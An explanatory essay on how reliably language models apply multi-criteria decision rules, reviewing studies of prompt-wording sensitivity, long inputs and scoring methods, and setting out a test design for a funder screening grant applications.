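*AI-Driven Patient Screening for Clinical Trials in Pancreatic Cancer* (Claessens, Simon and colleagues, 2026) tested an all-conditions rule on real patients. Three models read summaries of 85 people with pancreatic cancer and assessed whether each was eligible for the clinical trials open at the time. There were 341 decisions, averaging about 15 criteria each. Two oncologists assessed the same criteria separately, and a third settled their disagreements.

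| Model | Eligible cases wrongly rejected | Ineligible cases wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 16% | 8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 17% | 7% |
| Mistral 7B | 8% | 7% |

(The paper appears to swap its counts of these two errors. The rates here follow from the sensitivity and specificity it reports.)

GPT-4.5 and Claude were about twice as likely to reject an eligible patient as to accept an ineligible one. The earlier calculation for rules that require every condition to be met predicted this strictness. If errors were independent, a model with about 98.8% accuracy on each criterion would reject 16% of eligible patients. The models were too strict even though the study resolved unclear criteria in the patient's favour. Claessens and colleagues say Mistral may have done better because it was trained in French, the language of the summaries.

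The models disagreed with the oncologists more often on criteria with more words. Longer criteria often contain several conditions or exceptions, so the cause could be the number of conditions and exceptions rather than the length.

*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) tests a way to separate mistakes in reading from mistakes in applying the criteria. A language model translates the criteria and the patient's details into logical statements, and ordinary software works out whether the patient qualifies. On two public benchmarks, this was more accurate than having a language model decide.

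### Insurance plans for three customers

Choosing an insurance plan means weighing cost against risk. Mainali, Sureshbabu and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4 and GPT-5 with an older kind of algorithm on such choices in *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices*. Each question described a household, including details such as its medical history and type of employment, and offered four plan options. The questions concerned costs such as the deductible, the amount a customer pays before the insurer starts to contribute. The system had to choose as one of three invented customers would: one who avoids risk, one who accepts it and one in between.

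The algorithm searched 5,000 solved examples for similar cases. The language models were given no examples, but answered each question ten times. They gave five answers in the role of the right customer, which counted as votes for an option, and five in the roles of the other two customers, which counted as votes against it.

GPT-4 and the algorithm both scored 89.2%, and GPT-5 scored 89.5%. That is a difference of about nine decisions in 3,000, so the newer model brought no clear benefit. Both language models were almost perfect for the two extreme customers but did worse than the algorithm for the one in between. Mainali and colleagues suggest that moderate risk tolerance is hard to describe in words. The voting may also contribute, because the middle customer can share a best option with either of the others and so lose votes.

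The study is weak evidence about how well language models agree with people, because the right answers depended on a neural network's estimate of the risk each option implied and no human reviewer chose the plans.

### Longer files are often harder cases

Real files usually differ in more than length. In *Zero-Shot Classification of Postoperative Complications From Real-World Discharge Letters*, Warmer, Arzideh and colleagues (2026) had models read letters about 650 liver operations and grade the complications from none to death. Four models with downloadable weights agreed with a senior surgeon on 75% to 78% of letters, compared with 51% for always answering "none".

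With each extra 1,000 characters, these models' odds of giving the right grade fell by 10% to 17%. At that rate, a model that was right 77% of the time would be right only 57% to 66% of the time on letters 5,000 characters longer. That is a steep fall for about three extra pages, so something besides length is probably involved. Patients with serious complications may well get longer letters, and the models did worse on the rarer grades, which are mostly the serious ones. The analysis included only length, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

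Yao, Nédellec and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency–accuracy correlation in hard-prompted LLMs for entity and relation extraction*, ran into the same problem with documents about plant health. Longer documents contained more facts to extract, and accuracy fell as length and the number of facts increased. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, by contrast, the total length of a patient's notes was almost uncorrelated with the accuracy of the model's summary (0.05). Summaries tended to be more accurate when admission notes were longer and less complete when progress notes were longer.

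Comparing sites doesn't solve the problem. Fang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching*, tested a system that recommends clinical trials, using past cases from five sites:

| Site | Average words per note | Trials to choose from | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient recruitment office | 22 | 1,373 | 19 |
| Patient advocacy group | 33 | 649 | 10 |
| University of Illinois | 194 | 1,871 | 15 |
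| National Cancer Institute | 325 | 9 | 100 |
| University of Pittsburgh | 987 | 17 | 144 |

The sites with the longest notes had the fewest trials, so a difference in accuracy between sites could come from the length of the notes, the number of options or the type of document. In about 91% of cases, the system's top ten included a trial that clinicians recommended. This headline result also depends on the mix of sites, because most cases came from the two sites with 9 and 17 trials, where a top ten covers all or most of the list.

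Kanhere and Narasimhan (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, had six models judge how urgently a patient needed care at five points in the same conversation with a nurse, so differences between patients could not explain changes from one point to the next. The models picked up relevant facts from later in the conversation but gave the correct level of urgency a lower probability as it went on. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the reference, the best model scored 0.295 and three clinicians scored 0.887 to 0.929. The conversations were invented, mostly by a language model, and each new turn added both text and evidence, so the study cannot separate the effect of a longer record from the effect of more evidence.

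Researchers can test whether an attribute affects a model's output by changing only that attribute in a real record. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) did this with mortgage applications, comparing each original from a minority neighbourhood with a copy that placed the applicant in a white one. The models' reasons for refusal matched the lender's poorly in both versions. For three of the four models, the match was slightly worse in the originals, mostly because the models added reasons the lender had not given. The change of neighbourhood must have caused that difference, since everything else in the applications was the same.

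## Experiments that change only the wording or layout

A funder can also keep its applications and rules the same and change only how the prompt presents them. It might put the cutoffs in a table instead of a paragraph, list "reject" before "fund", or write "approve" for "fund". The correct decision doesn't change, so a reliable model should make the same decision. Studies report different rates of consistency, and much of the difference comes from how researchers score the answers.

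### Large swings from small changes

By 2024, many researchers regarded sensitivity to wording as a basic weakness of language models. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) tested layout alone in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They kept the words of each prompt and changed the capitalization, the spacing, the punctuation after labels such as "Passage:" and the numbering of the options. On each of 53 tasks, they tried ten layouts and recorded the spread, which is the difference in accuracy between the best and worst layouts.

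The median spread was 7.5 points, and the largest, for Llama 2 13B, was 76. A wider search with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 found a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. Changing the layout could also reverse which model scored higher. If Llama 2 13B or 70B beat the other by at least two points in one layout, there was a 14% chance that the loser would win by at least two points in another.

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, tested about 200 paraphrases of the instructions for most tasks. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the average performance of Flan-T5-large by 28% and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46%. On one task, the model T0pp ranked first of 11 models with one paraphrase and ninth with another.

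That last example exaggerates the typical effect, because the researchers chose the two paraphrases that produced the most different rankings out of roughly 15,000 possible pairs. Each score came from only 100 examples, so chance alone would produce some striking reversals among so many pairs. But chance doesn't explain the whole effect, because the paraphrases made a statistically significant difference on 21 of the 25 tasks tested this way.

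Wording could also change what researchers concluded about how models decide. *Exploring the Sensitivity of LLMs’ Decision-Making Capabilities* (Loya, Sinha and Futrell, 2023) repeated a psychological experiment in which models had to balance trying new options against sticking with good ones. An earlier study had found that models did not make this trade-off as people do, but in this one they did after simple changes to the prompt.

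### Right answers marked wrong

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, asked whether models were changing their answers or only expressing them differently. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 versions of each prompt.

Suppose a question about a novel has the reference answer "50 years". A common marking rule counts the words that the model's answer shares with the reference. Precision is the share of the model's words that appear in the reference, recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the model's answer, and the score is

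F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the model writes "Fifty years", only "years" matches. Precision and recall are both 1/2, so the score is 0.5. If another version of the prompt leads the model to write "It took fifty years", precision drops to 1/4 and the score to 0.33, though both answers are correct. Exact matching, which Mizrahi and colleagues used for most of their tasks, would give both answers zero.

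Multiple-choice tests have a similar problem. In log-likelihood scoring, the researcher calculates how probable each option is as the start of the model's reply and counts the most probable one as its answer, without having the model write anything. But one of the 12 prompts asks for a reply in the form "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that follows this instruction will start with "I", so the probabilities of the letters A to D at that point are a poor measure of its choice.

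Hua and colleagues then let the models write their answers and had another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judge whether each answer matched the reference. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 9B under log-likelihood scoring had ranged from 25% (chance level) to 90% across the prompts, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. For the four open models, the average rank correlation between the model rankings from different prompts rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

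The standard deviation also fell for the older Llama 2 7B, from 14.1 points to 1.8, so newer training can't be the reason. Scoring can also be stable without a language model as judge. A mathematics benchmark marked by a program that recognises equivalent expressions gave nearly the same rankings with every prompt.

Rigid marking can therefore create most of the apparent sensitivity, but we don't know how much it contributed to the earlier results. Sclar and colleagues mostly used the kind of probability scoring that Hua and colleagues criticise, and found even larger spreads when they compared the start of each reply with the expected answer. Nobody has re-marked those experiments with a judge. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reports that the problem persists in open models of 70 to 120 billion parameters. Its remedy is to phrase each answer option in several ways and score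 the option by its most probable phrasing, which narrowed the gap between the models' scores in English and Spanish.

A judge model can introduce its own errors. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examines how judges' verdicts depend on the wording of their instructions, such as "Compare" or "Your task is to compare". In the study by Hua and colleagues, the judge agreed closely with three human markers on most benchmarks, but less closely on the questions about novels. A funder can avoid most of these errors by having the model choose from fixed options and writing a program that treats "£480k" and "£480,000" as the same sum.

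Individual answers can change even when the average is stable. The human markers checked 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 prompts. Gemma 2 was either right every time or wrong every time on 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions, but on only 52% of the harder science questions in GPQA Diamond. This is a strict test, because even a 5% chance of a change with each prompt would leave only about 54% of questions unaffected after 12 prompts. Even so, an applicant whose case is as hard for the model as a GPQA question could win or lose because of a paraphrase, while the funder's overall accuracy barely changed. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern when they added padding.

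### Rewording the question or changing the task

Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan (2025), in *Promptception*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in the same month. They tested ten models on multiple-choice questions about images and videos, using 61 different prompts, and found that accuracy shifted by up to 15%. The two closed models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, were more sensitive than most of the open ones.

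Faulty marking is not the explanation here. The researchers checked their answer-reading software by hand for two models, and it identified the intended option more than 99% of the time. The prompts themselves explain more. These are results on MMMU-Pro, a set of exam questions with images and, in this version, four options:

| Instruction | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | InternVL2.5-38B (open) |
|---|---|---|---|
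| Answer directly with the letter | 53.5% | 58.3% | 59.3% |
| The same, with misspellings | 53.7% | 57.2% | 59.6% |
| Put the answer on the last line | 66.2% | 65.8% | 57.7% |
| Work through the question step by step | 68.0% | 65.1% | 55.8% |
| Act as a careless student | 39.6% | 18.3% | 54.7% |

Misspellings hardly mattered. The big changes came from prompts that told the model to work differently. Gemini scored 18.3% when told to act as a careless student, below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that it was avoiding answers it knew to be right. A model that follows instructions well should do worse when told to be careless, so some of the closed models' sensitivity to prompts reflects their ability to follow instructions.

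Across the seven prompts that changed only the layout or the position of the instruction, GPT-4o's accuracy ranged from 52.4% to 56.2%, Gemini's from 56.6% to 59.5% and InternVL's from 59.3% to 59.9%. The two studies therefore conflict much less than their headline results suggest. Hua and colleagues measured the effect of rewording a request, while Ismithdeen and colleagues included many prompts that make a different request with the same correct answer.

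The comparison between open and closed models is also weakened because many prompts ended differently for each group. In the step-by-step prompts, one ending asked for only the letter of the answer, while the other asked for the letter on the last line, which left room to reason first. The closed models' gains suggest that they received the second ending. The difference in endings can't explain the whole gap, because InternVL did not benefit even from the plain instruction to put its answer on the last line.

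For a funder, that instruction is the most useful finding in the table, because it raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 12.7 points, probably by letting the model reason before it answered. Telling a model to "reply only with fund or reject" could reduce accuracy by a similar amount. Both closed models in this study are several generations old, and the risk should be smaller with newer models that reason before replying by default.

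Evidence on newer models and actual choices is more reassuring. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asked four models what they would attend to first in situations such as rain falling on both a painting and a dog in a waterproof coat. Paraphrasing 262 of these prompts produced no statistically reliable change in how often the models put the living subject first. Individual choices may still have changed, with shifts in opposite directions cancelling out.

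### Headings, tables and long inputs

Layout might matter more when a prompt contains more items. *Prompt Design at Scale* tested this with 10 to 160 rules for writing a short essay, such as words to include or avoid. The rules were written as markdown (a simple markup for headings and bullet points), plain text, flowing prose or a table. They were placed either in the system prompt, where a developer puts standing instructions, or in the user's message. A program checked whether the essay followed each rule.

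No layout prevented the near-total loss of joint accuracy at 80 rules. Layout mostly made little difference to the share of rules followed. In the two Claude models, Markdown never beat plain text by more than about two points. Qwen 35B did better with plain text, by 4.8 points at 160 rules.

Moving the rules mattered at least as much. With 160 rules, putting them in the user's message instead of the system prompt had these effects on the share followed:

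- Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 6.6 points.
- Qwen 35B gained 5.1 points.
- Claude Sonnet 5 showed no clear change.
- Qwen 27B lost 1.8 points.
- Gemini 3.5 Flash lost 8.7 points.

Each comparison uses 80 essays per position, and a single failed essay can break many rules at once, so Qwen 27B's small loss may be due to chance. The larger effects go in opposite directions for different models, so a funder can't rely on the position that worked best for someone else's model.

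Gemini Flash was also the exception on layout. With 80 rules, the share it followed was 15.0 points lower when the rules came in a table than in plain text, and 10.7 points lower when they came as prose. In many of these cases, it returned only a fragment of what looked like its own checking of the rules instead of an essay. None of the other four models lost more than 2.5 points, so an average over all five would have hidden how badly Gemini Flash failed.

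The study's second experiment is closer to looking up attributes in a file. It used an invented encyclopedia of 8,780 star systems, guilds and creatures, each with attributes such as a founding year or a discoverer. The models answered questions about single attributes from extracts of 2,000 to 512,000 tokens. Up to 64,000 tokens, every model was almost perfect in every layout. Beyond that, layout could make a large difference:

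| Model and nominal length | Markdown | Plain text | Prose | Table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, 128,000 tokens | 82% | 38% | 87% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, 256,000 tokens | 95% | 85% | 97% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, 512,000 tokens | 67% | 87% | 67% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, 512,000 tokens | 100% | 93% | 97% | 95% |

Each percentage comes from 20 questions asked three times, so differences of a few points mean little. Haiku's drop on plain text is far too large to be chance. It also makes it less clear that length does the harm, because the plain version contained the same facts and was the shortest, at about 94,000 tokens compared with 128,000 for the table. Plain text differed from markdown only in lacking heading and bold markers, which may help a model tell where one record ends and the next begins. The markers can't always help, though, because plain text was Sonnet's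 best layout at 512,000 tokens.

Layout may also affect whether a model answers. In about three quarters of its errors with markdown at 512,000 tokens, Sonnet replied that it had too little information. No model invented an answer in any of 5,760 attempts at questions about facts that the text did not contain.

A single 4,000-token application is well within the range where layout made no difference to lookups. Thirty applications in one prompt would total about 120,000 tokens, a length at which Haiku's accuracy depended heavily on layout.

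### Reordered, relabelled and negated questions

Decision models write no free text, so their inconsistencies can't be due to how free text is graded. If rewording a question changes their probabilities, it can change what the funder does. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis introduced AA-Symmetry, which tests for such changes with 120 questions in 440 variations. Some variations reorder the options, some swap their labels, and some negate a yes/no question. For example, a model that answers yes to "Is this application eligible?" should answer no to "Is this application ineligible?"

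| Decision model | Questions with the same answer across variations |
|---|---|
| Mammoth 27B | 99% |
| Drex Max v1.1 | 91% |
| GLiDE v1.2 | 88% |
| Clef | 67% |

Clef changed its answer on about 40 of the 120 questions. Each question had fewer than four variations on average, so this result would occur if any one variation had about a 10% chance of changing the answer. With 12 variations, the same chance would leave only 28% of questions unaffected, so these percentages can't be compared directly with the 52% for Gemma 2 on GPQA Diamond.

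Mammoth scored highest for consistency largely because it declined to answer. According to Artificial Analysis, it consistently and confidently responded that it did not know, which the test counts as consistent. A model that declined every question would get a perfect score without making any decisions. Declining is sometimes the right response, and Mammoth was also within a point of the leading decision models on the overall index, so its result is not just an artifact of how the test treats declined questions. But its 99% consistency score doesn't measure how many of its decisions were correct.

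Like misreadings, small inconsistencies add up over a whole record. If rewording has a 2% chance of changing each answer, independently of the others, about a third of records with twenty attributes will have at least one changed answer.

### The most accurate prompt and the most stable one

A funder that tries several prompts on past applications will naturally keep the most accurate one. In *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction*, Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani and colleagues (2026) tested whether the most accurate prompt is also the most stable. They work for Century Health, which runs a system for extracting data from patient records. They measured stability by the flip rate, the share of cases in which a paraphrase of the prompt changes the model's answer, averaged over three paraphrases.

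The two qualities did not go together. When Llama 3 70B judged whether a patient's record supported a clinician's request, prompts with similar accuracy had very different flip rates. The researchers then built a procedure that improves a prompt in repeated rounds:

1. It measures the prompt's accuracy and flip rate.
2. It collects cases that the model got wrong or that changed with the paraphrase.
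3. A language model proposes new prompts based on those cases.
4. The procedure keeps the best new prompt if it scores higher than the current one.

They ran it once with accuracy as the only goal and once with a joint score of 0.5 × accuracy − 0.5 × flip rate. Each figure below is an average of three runs on 50 cases.

| Model and task | Accuracy, accuracy-only goal | Accuracy, joint goal | Flip rate, accuracy-only goal | Flip rate, joint goal |
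|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick, is the request supported? | 63.3% | 52.7% | 30.9% | 3.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b, is an answer correct? | 58.0% | 53.3% | 45.3% | 26.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, is an answer correct? | 68.0% | 65.3% | 8.9% | 1.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, type of multiple sclerosis | 83.3% | 84.0% | 7.3% | 8.2% |

The joint goal lowered the flip rate in eight of the nine combinations of model and task, and lowered accuracy in seven. Many of these changes are small, and with 50 cases, one answer changes a score by two points. The procedure also seems to have selected prompts using the same cases as the final scores, which would make all the figures too favorable.

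The joint score can favor an inaccurate prompt, as it does for Llama 4 Maverick. The accuracy-only prompt scores 0.5 × 0.633 − 0.5 × 0.309 = 0.162, and the joint prompt scores 0.5 × 0.527 − 0.5 × 0.036 = 0.246. The procedure therefore selects a prompt that gets a yes/no question right barely more than half the time. A model could reach such a low flip rate by answering yes to nearly everything. A funder would do better to set a minimum accuracy and choose the most stable prompt above it.

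Accuracy and stability can differ this much only while accuracy is modest. Two prompts can give different answers to a case only if at least one of them is wrong. If they are wrong on shares e₁ and e₂ of the cases, then

flip rate ≤ e₁ + e₂

Two prompts can give different answers on up to 74% of cases if each is 63% accurate, but on at most 2% if each is 99% accurate. This helps explain why the larger models in the study tended to be more accurate and more stable. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* also found, across 50 open models, that larger ones were less sensitive to small changes in the prompt.

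The limit applies only if the model stays accurate under both prompts, and testing one prompt can't establish that. The model's confidence also doesn't reliably predict which cases will flip. MedGemma 4B, a small medical model, tended to be more confident in answers that stayed the same after paraphrasing, but the rank correlation was only 0.20 and could have been due to chance. Kolbeinsson and colleagues point out that different teams in a hospital often edit the same prompt for their own use. A funder's programme officers may do the same, and the accuracy measured for the original prompt may not hold for their versions.

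## How to design a test that does not depend on its wording

If a funder's programme officers each write their own prompt, testing one prompt won't show how accurate the others will be. The funder needs the average accuracy over the wordings its staff might use. It also needs to know whether long files or long lists of criteria cause the errors, because it can shorten a file by removing attachments, but dropping criteria would change what it funds.

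### Applications with a known answer

The surest way to know the right answer is to generate the applications. For this test, all twenty attributes are scores from 1 to 6, and a program makes each application in four steps:

1. It draws twenty scores at random.
2. It multiplies each score by a weight of 0, 1 or 2 and adds up the products. The prompt will give the model the same weights.
3. It records "fund" if the total reaches a pass mark and "reject" if it doesn't.
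4. It writes each score into a sentence somewhere in a 4,000-token application.

Suppose five attributes count. Importance and feasibility each have a weight of 2, and the team, data management and ethics each have a weight of 1. The pass mark is 25. An application that scores 5, 3, 4, 2 and 3 on these attributes, in that order, gets 2×5 + 2×3 + 4 + 2 + 3 = 25 points, so the right answer is "fund".

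A model could get many of these decisions right by a shortcut, such as forming a general impression of all twenty scores. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) faced a similar problem in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* when testing whether models notice that an answer cites a technical standard that a newer one has replaced. They paired each faulty answer with a correct version that cited the same standard but concerned a date before the replacement. In a pilot, the correct versions exposed a model that would have done very well on the faulty answers alone, because it objected to almost every old citation, whatever the date.

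The funder can make two altered copies of each application that lies close to the pass mark. In one copy, the funder changes a score that counts by enough to reverse the correct decision, and in the other, changes a score with a weight of 0 by the same amount, which should not affect the decision. A model that judges by general impression will tend to react to both changes.

### Separating load from length

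The test uses a factorial design, covering all nine combinations of three loads (5, 10 or 20 attributes with a weight above 0) and three input lengths (4,000, 16,000 or 64,000 tokens). Padding makes up the extra length. The prompt always lists all twenty weights, including the zeros, so a higher load adds no text.

These invented results show how to read such a test:

| Attributes that count | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
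|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 94% | 92% |
| 10 | 90% | 87% | 82% |
| 20 | 82% | 75% | 62% |

Greater length lowers accuracy by 3 points at a low load (top row), and a higher load lowers it by 13 points in a short file (first column). If the two losses simply added up, accuracy in the bottom right corner would be 79%, but it is 62%. In this example, length therefore lowers accuracy much more when the model has more to weigh. Lin and colleagues did not test for such a combined effect.

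When only five attributes count, the other fifteen scores are distractors, so this design reduces the number of distractors as it raises the load. If distractors make the model's decisions worse, the test will understate the effect of load. The funder can check this by rerunning some applications with neutral sentences in place of the scores that don't count.

The padding should be connected prose, such as the history of the host university, because whitespace, masked tokens and shuffled sentences each affected models in ways that ordinary text may not. A program should also search the padding for anything that resembles a score.

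The test also has to vary where each item appears. If importance always came first, a model that gives more weight to early text would seem to give more weight to importance. The program therefore moves every score along by one place with each new application, so each attribute appears once in every place over twenty applications. At each length, it puts the padding before the scores in a third of the applications, after them in another third, and between them in the rest. It also lists "reject" before "fund" in half of the prompts.

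### Why the margins have to match

With random scores, a misread score would be less likely to change a decision with twenty attributes than one with five, because the more scores the program adds up, the further a typical total lies from the pass mark. Suppose two fifths of the attributes that count have a weight of 2 and the rest a weight of 1, and the pass mark is close to the average total. A change of three points or less would then reverse about 40% of the decisions with five attributes, but only 21% of those with twenty. This difference could hide a real loss of accuracy with twenty attributes.

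To prevent this, the program discards applications until every load has the same mix of margins. For example, a quarter of the decisions at each load could reverse with a change of 1 point, a quarter with 3, a quarter with 6 and a quarter with 10. Half the decisions in each group would be "fund". Each application keeps the same scores at all three lengths, so the margins already match across lengths.

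Accuracy will still fall with load even if the model reads each attribute just as well. In the earlier example of majority votes, a model that misread 3% of attributes got 22% of the 11 to 10 cases wrong. With five attributes split 3 to 2, it would get only 8% wrong, because the margin is still one vote but there are fewer attributes to misread. The funder should therefore calculate how far accuracy would fall if the model's per-attribute accuracy stayed the same as at the lowest load. Only a larger fall is evidence that a higher load makes the model read or combine attributes less well.

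### Wording as a sample

The funder can't test every possible prompt, just as it can't test every possible application. It can treat both as samples. Suppose it runs P wordings on each of I items, where an item is one application at one load and length. The variance of the average score is then

wording variance/P + item variance/I + residual variance/(P × I)

The wording variance measures how much accuracy, averaged over all possible items, differs from one wording to another. The item variance measures how much items differ in difficulty. The residual variance covers everything else, including chance and cases where a particular wording confuses the model about a particular application. The square root of the sum is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured average and the average that unlimited wordings and items would give.

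Take a model with 80% accuracy and 500 items. Single answers are either right or wrong, so their total variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Suppose accuracy has a standard deviation of 4 points between wordings, which makes the wording variance 0.04² = 0.0016. As a cautious assumption, let nearly all the rest be item variance, and round that to 0.16:

- With one wording, the standard error is √(0.0016 + 0.16/500) ≈ 4.4 points.
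- With ten wordings, it is √(0.0016/10 + 0.16/500) ≈ 2.2 points.

With one wording, the usual 95% range runs from about 71% to 89%, which is too wide to be very useful. Testing more applications hardly narrows it. Testing one wording on 5,000 applications takes as many requests as testing ten wordings on 500 each, but the standard error with one wording is still just over 4 points, and adding more applications cannot bring it below 4.

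The funder can test ten wordings without making ten times as many requests by assigning each application one of the ten at random, so that each wording gets 50 applications. This takes 500 requests, and under the same cautious assumption the standard error is again 2.2 points. Each application should keep its wording at every length and with every model, so that those comparisons stay fair. But 50 applications give a poor estimate of how good any single wording is. The funder could run all ten wordings on all the applications in one of the nine combinations to measure the spread, and assign wordings at random in the other eight.

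Using one wording per application instead of ten would cut the cost of the test to a tenth. Running all ten wordings on 500 applications in each of the nine combinations would take 45,000 requests and about 1.26 billion input tokens. Almeida (2026), in *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, puts the price of existing language models at $0.20 to $10 per million input tokens, so the full test would cost between about $250 and $12,600, plus the charge for output tokens.

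The number of wordings worth including depends on how much wording affects the results. When Hua and colleagues had a language model mark the answers on ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation between 12 wordings ranged from about 0.5 to 2 points across seven models. With a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard error in the example would be 2.0 points with one wording and 1.8 with ten. Good scoring can therefore improve a test more than extra wordings. Some of the observed spread is also due to chance. If the residual variance were 0.08, the averages of ten equally good wordings on 500 applications would still have a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, so the funder should subtract the part due to chance before concluding that wording matters.

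The formula assumes that the wordings are a fair sample of the ones staff will use. Hua and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase their prompts, but ten paraphrases by one model may resemble each other more than ten prompts by ten officers. It would be better to have several officers write a prompt from the same description of the rules. Each prompt has to include the same weights and allow the same amount of reasoning, because otherwise differences in the results could come from a change of task as well as from the wording.

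An average can also hide a bad prompt. If wordings have an average accuracy of 80% and a standard deviation of 4 points, about one officer in twenty will have a prompt with less than 73.5% accuracy. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024) presents PromptEval, a method for estimating the distribution of scores over hundreds of prompts with the computation needed for two to four ordinary evaluations. It worked well on several popular benchmarks, but it does not determine which prompts to include, and a precise estimate over the wrong set would not help the funder.

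### Comparing two models

To choose between two models, the funder should give both the same applications in the same wordings and subtract one score from the other each time. An application that is hard for both models then affects neither more than the other, and a prompt that lowers both scores equally makes no difference. Here is an invented example:

| Wording | Model A | Model B | Difference |
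|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 74% | +4 |
| 2 | 84% | 80% | +4 |
| 3 | 81% | 83% | −2 |

Both models score 6 points higher with the second wording than with the first, and the subtraction removes this effect. The subtraction can't remove the effect of the third wording, which raises B's score and lowers A's. This is called an interaction between model and wording. On average A leads by 2 points, but the standard error calculated from the three differences is also 2 points, so the lead could easily be chance. Someone who tested only the first wording would have reported a clear win for A.

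The variance of the average difference has the same form as before:

(model-by-wording variance)/P + (model-by-item variance)/I + residual variance/(P × I)

Suppose the accuracy gap between two models varies across wordings with a standard deviation of 3 points, and one model is right and the other wrong on 15% of the applications. If the funder tests both models on the same 500 applications with the same ten wordings, the standard error of the difference is √(0.0009/10 + 0.15/500) ≈ 2.0 points. Testing each model on separate applications with separate wordings would raise it to about 3.1 points. If both models are tested on the same applications but with only one wording, the standard error is 3.5 points, and adding applications can't bring it below 3.

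In one such interaction, the table of rules hurt Gemini 3.5 Flash far more than the other four models. A comparison that used only the table would have made Gemini look much worse than the others.

### Tracing errors to their causes

The first control is a short version of each application that contains only the twenty scores. If the model gets the short version wrong too, length can't be the main problem. Counting losses only among the applications that the model decided correctly in the short version exaggerates the effect of length. A model with an 80% chance of being right on every application would get 20% of those applications wrong even if it saw the short version again. The funder can avoid this by comparing results on all the applications, or by running the short version twice and subtracting the losses on the second short run from the losses on the long version.

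A recitation check helps to separate misreading from misjudging. After the decision, so that it can't influence it, the model lists the scores that count. A program applies the weights to the listed scores and compares its own decision with the model's. Suppose the model makes 100 wrong decisions, and in 70 of them the program reaches the right one from the model's list. Those 70 errors probably arose in the weighing or the adding, and the funder could avoid them by leaving the arithmetic to a spreadsheet. The other 30 are more likely to come from misread scores. (A model can list a score correctly without having used it, so this division is approximate.)

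Some decision models need the program to do the arithmetic. According to Botmonster Tech's *The Jev model writes no text and TypeSafe won't say how* (2026), TypeSafe, the company that makes Jev, warns in its documentation that Jev can't count, compare dates or do arithmetic. Asking Jev for a weighted total would mainly confirm that limitation. The funder would learn more by asking Jev for each score separately and having the program calculate the total.

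The program should also try some simple strategies, such as rejecting every application or adding up the scores without their weights. If adding up the unweighted scores gives the right decision 90% of the time, a model with 90% accuracy may not be using the weights. Shah and colleagues gave models a list of replaced standards and ran a plain lookup in that list as a similar baseline. When the list was correct, the models and the lookup both caught nearly every fault. When the researchers removed an entry from the list, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught only 1 of the 24 faults affected, compared with 23 when it had the documents and no list. A funder that attaches a summary sheet to each application could cause the same kind of error if the sheet is incomplete, so it should test the model with and without the sheet.

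Reasoning effort has to stay the same across all nine combinations and, as far as possible, across models. The funder should also record how many tokens each model writes, because padding can shorten a model's reasoning even when the effort setting stays the same. Running the test at two levels of effort would show whether models do worse on long files because they reason less.

Repeating the same request shows how much of the variation is chance. In LayerLens' *Q1 2026 Frontier Model Report* (2026), the top five models on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, were within 0.4 points of each other, but scores varied by 1.3 points from run to run, so the order of those five models means very little. Repeated runs can't replace more applications, however. Braintrust (2026) ran seven models three times each on 225 generated tasks, with 25 tasks for each combination of subject and difficulty.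 At 80% accuracy, 25 tasks give a standard error of about 8 points, and more repeats would not reduce the part that comes from the choice of tasks.

Repeating a test doesn't reveal errors that the model makes every time, either. backnotprop (2026), in *Jev is the 🐠 at the poker table*, gave Jev a poker hand in which it held a straight and could see that its opponent held a flush, which beats a straight. In all five runs, Jev answered that it was ahead and bet everything it had. An error rate can't be estimated from this one hand.

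Finally, the program should score the decision and not its phrasing, so that "fund", "Fund." and "I would fund this application" all count as the same answer. Shah and colleagues counted a reply as an error if their program could not read it, which prevents a model from gaining by giving unclear answers. This rule suits a funder whose software would also fail to read such replies, but the funder should report their number separately, because a new output format may fix them. If a language model does the marking, the choice of marker can affect how much scores vary between wordings. Hua and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave nearly the same average scores on ARC-Challenge, but the standard deviation between wordings for Gemini's answers was 2.0 points when Gemini marked them and 0.5 when GPT-4o mini did.

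### Where the right answer comes from

The weights determine the right answer for generated applications, but someone has to supply it for real ones. Past funding decisions are an imperfect source because they also reflect how much money was left that year. DoorDash, the delivery company, makes a similar point about using models to review computer code. Whether a programmer accepts a model's comment depends partly on timing, urgency and who is responsible for the code, and accepted comments don't show which faults the model missed. Independent reviewers who settle their disagreements are a better source, though more expensive.

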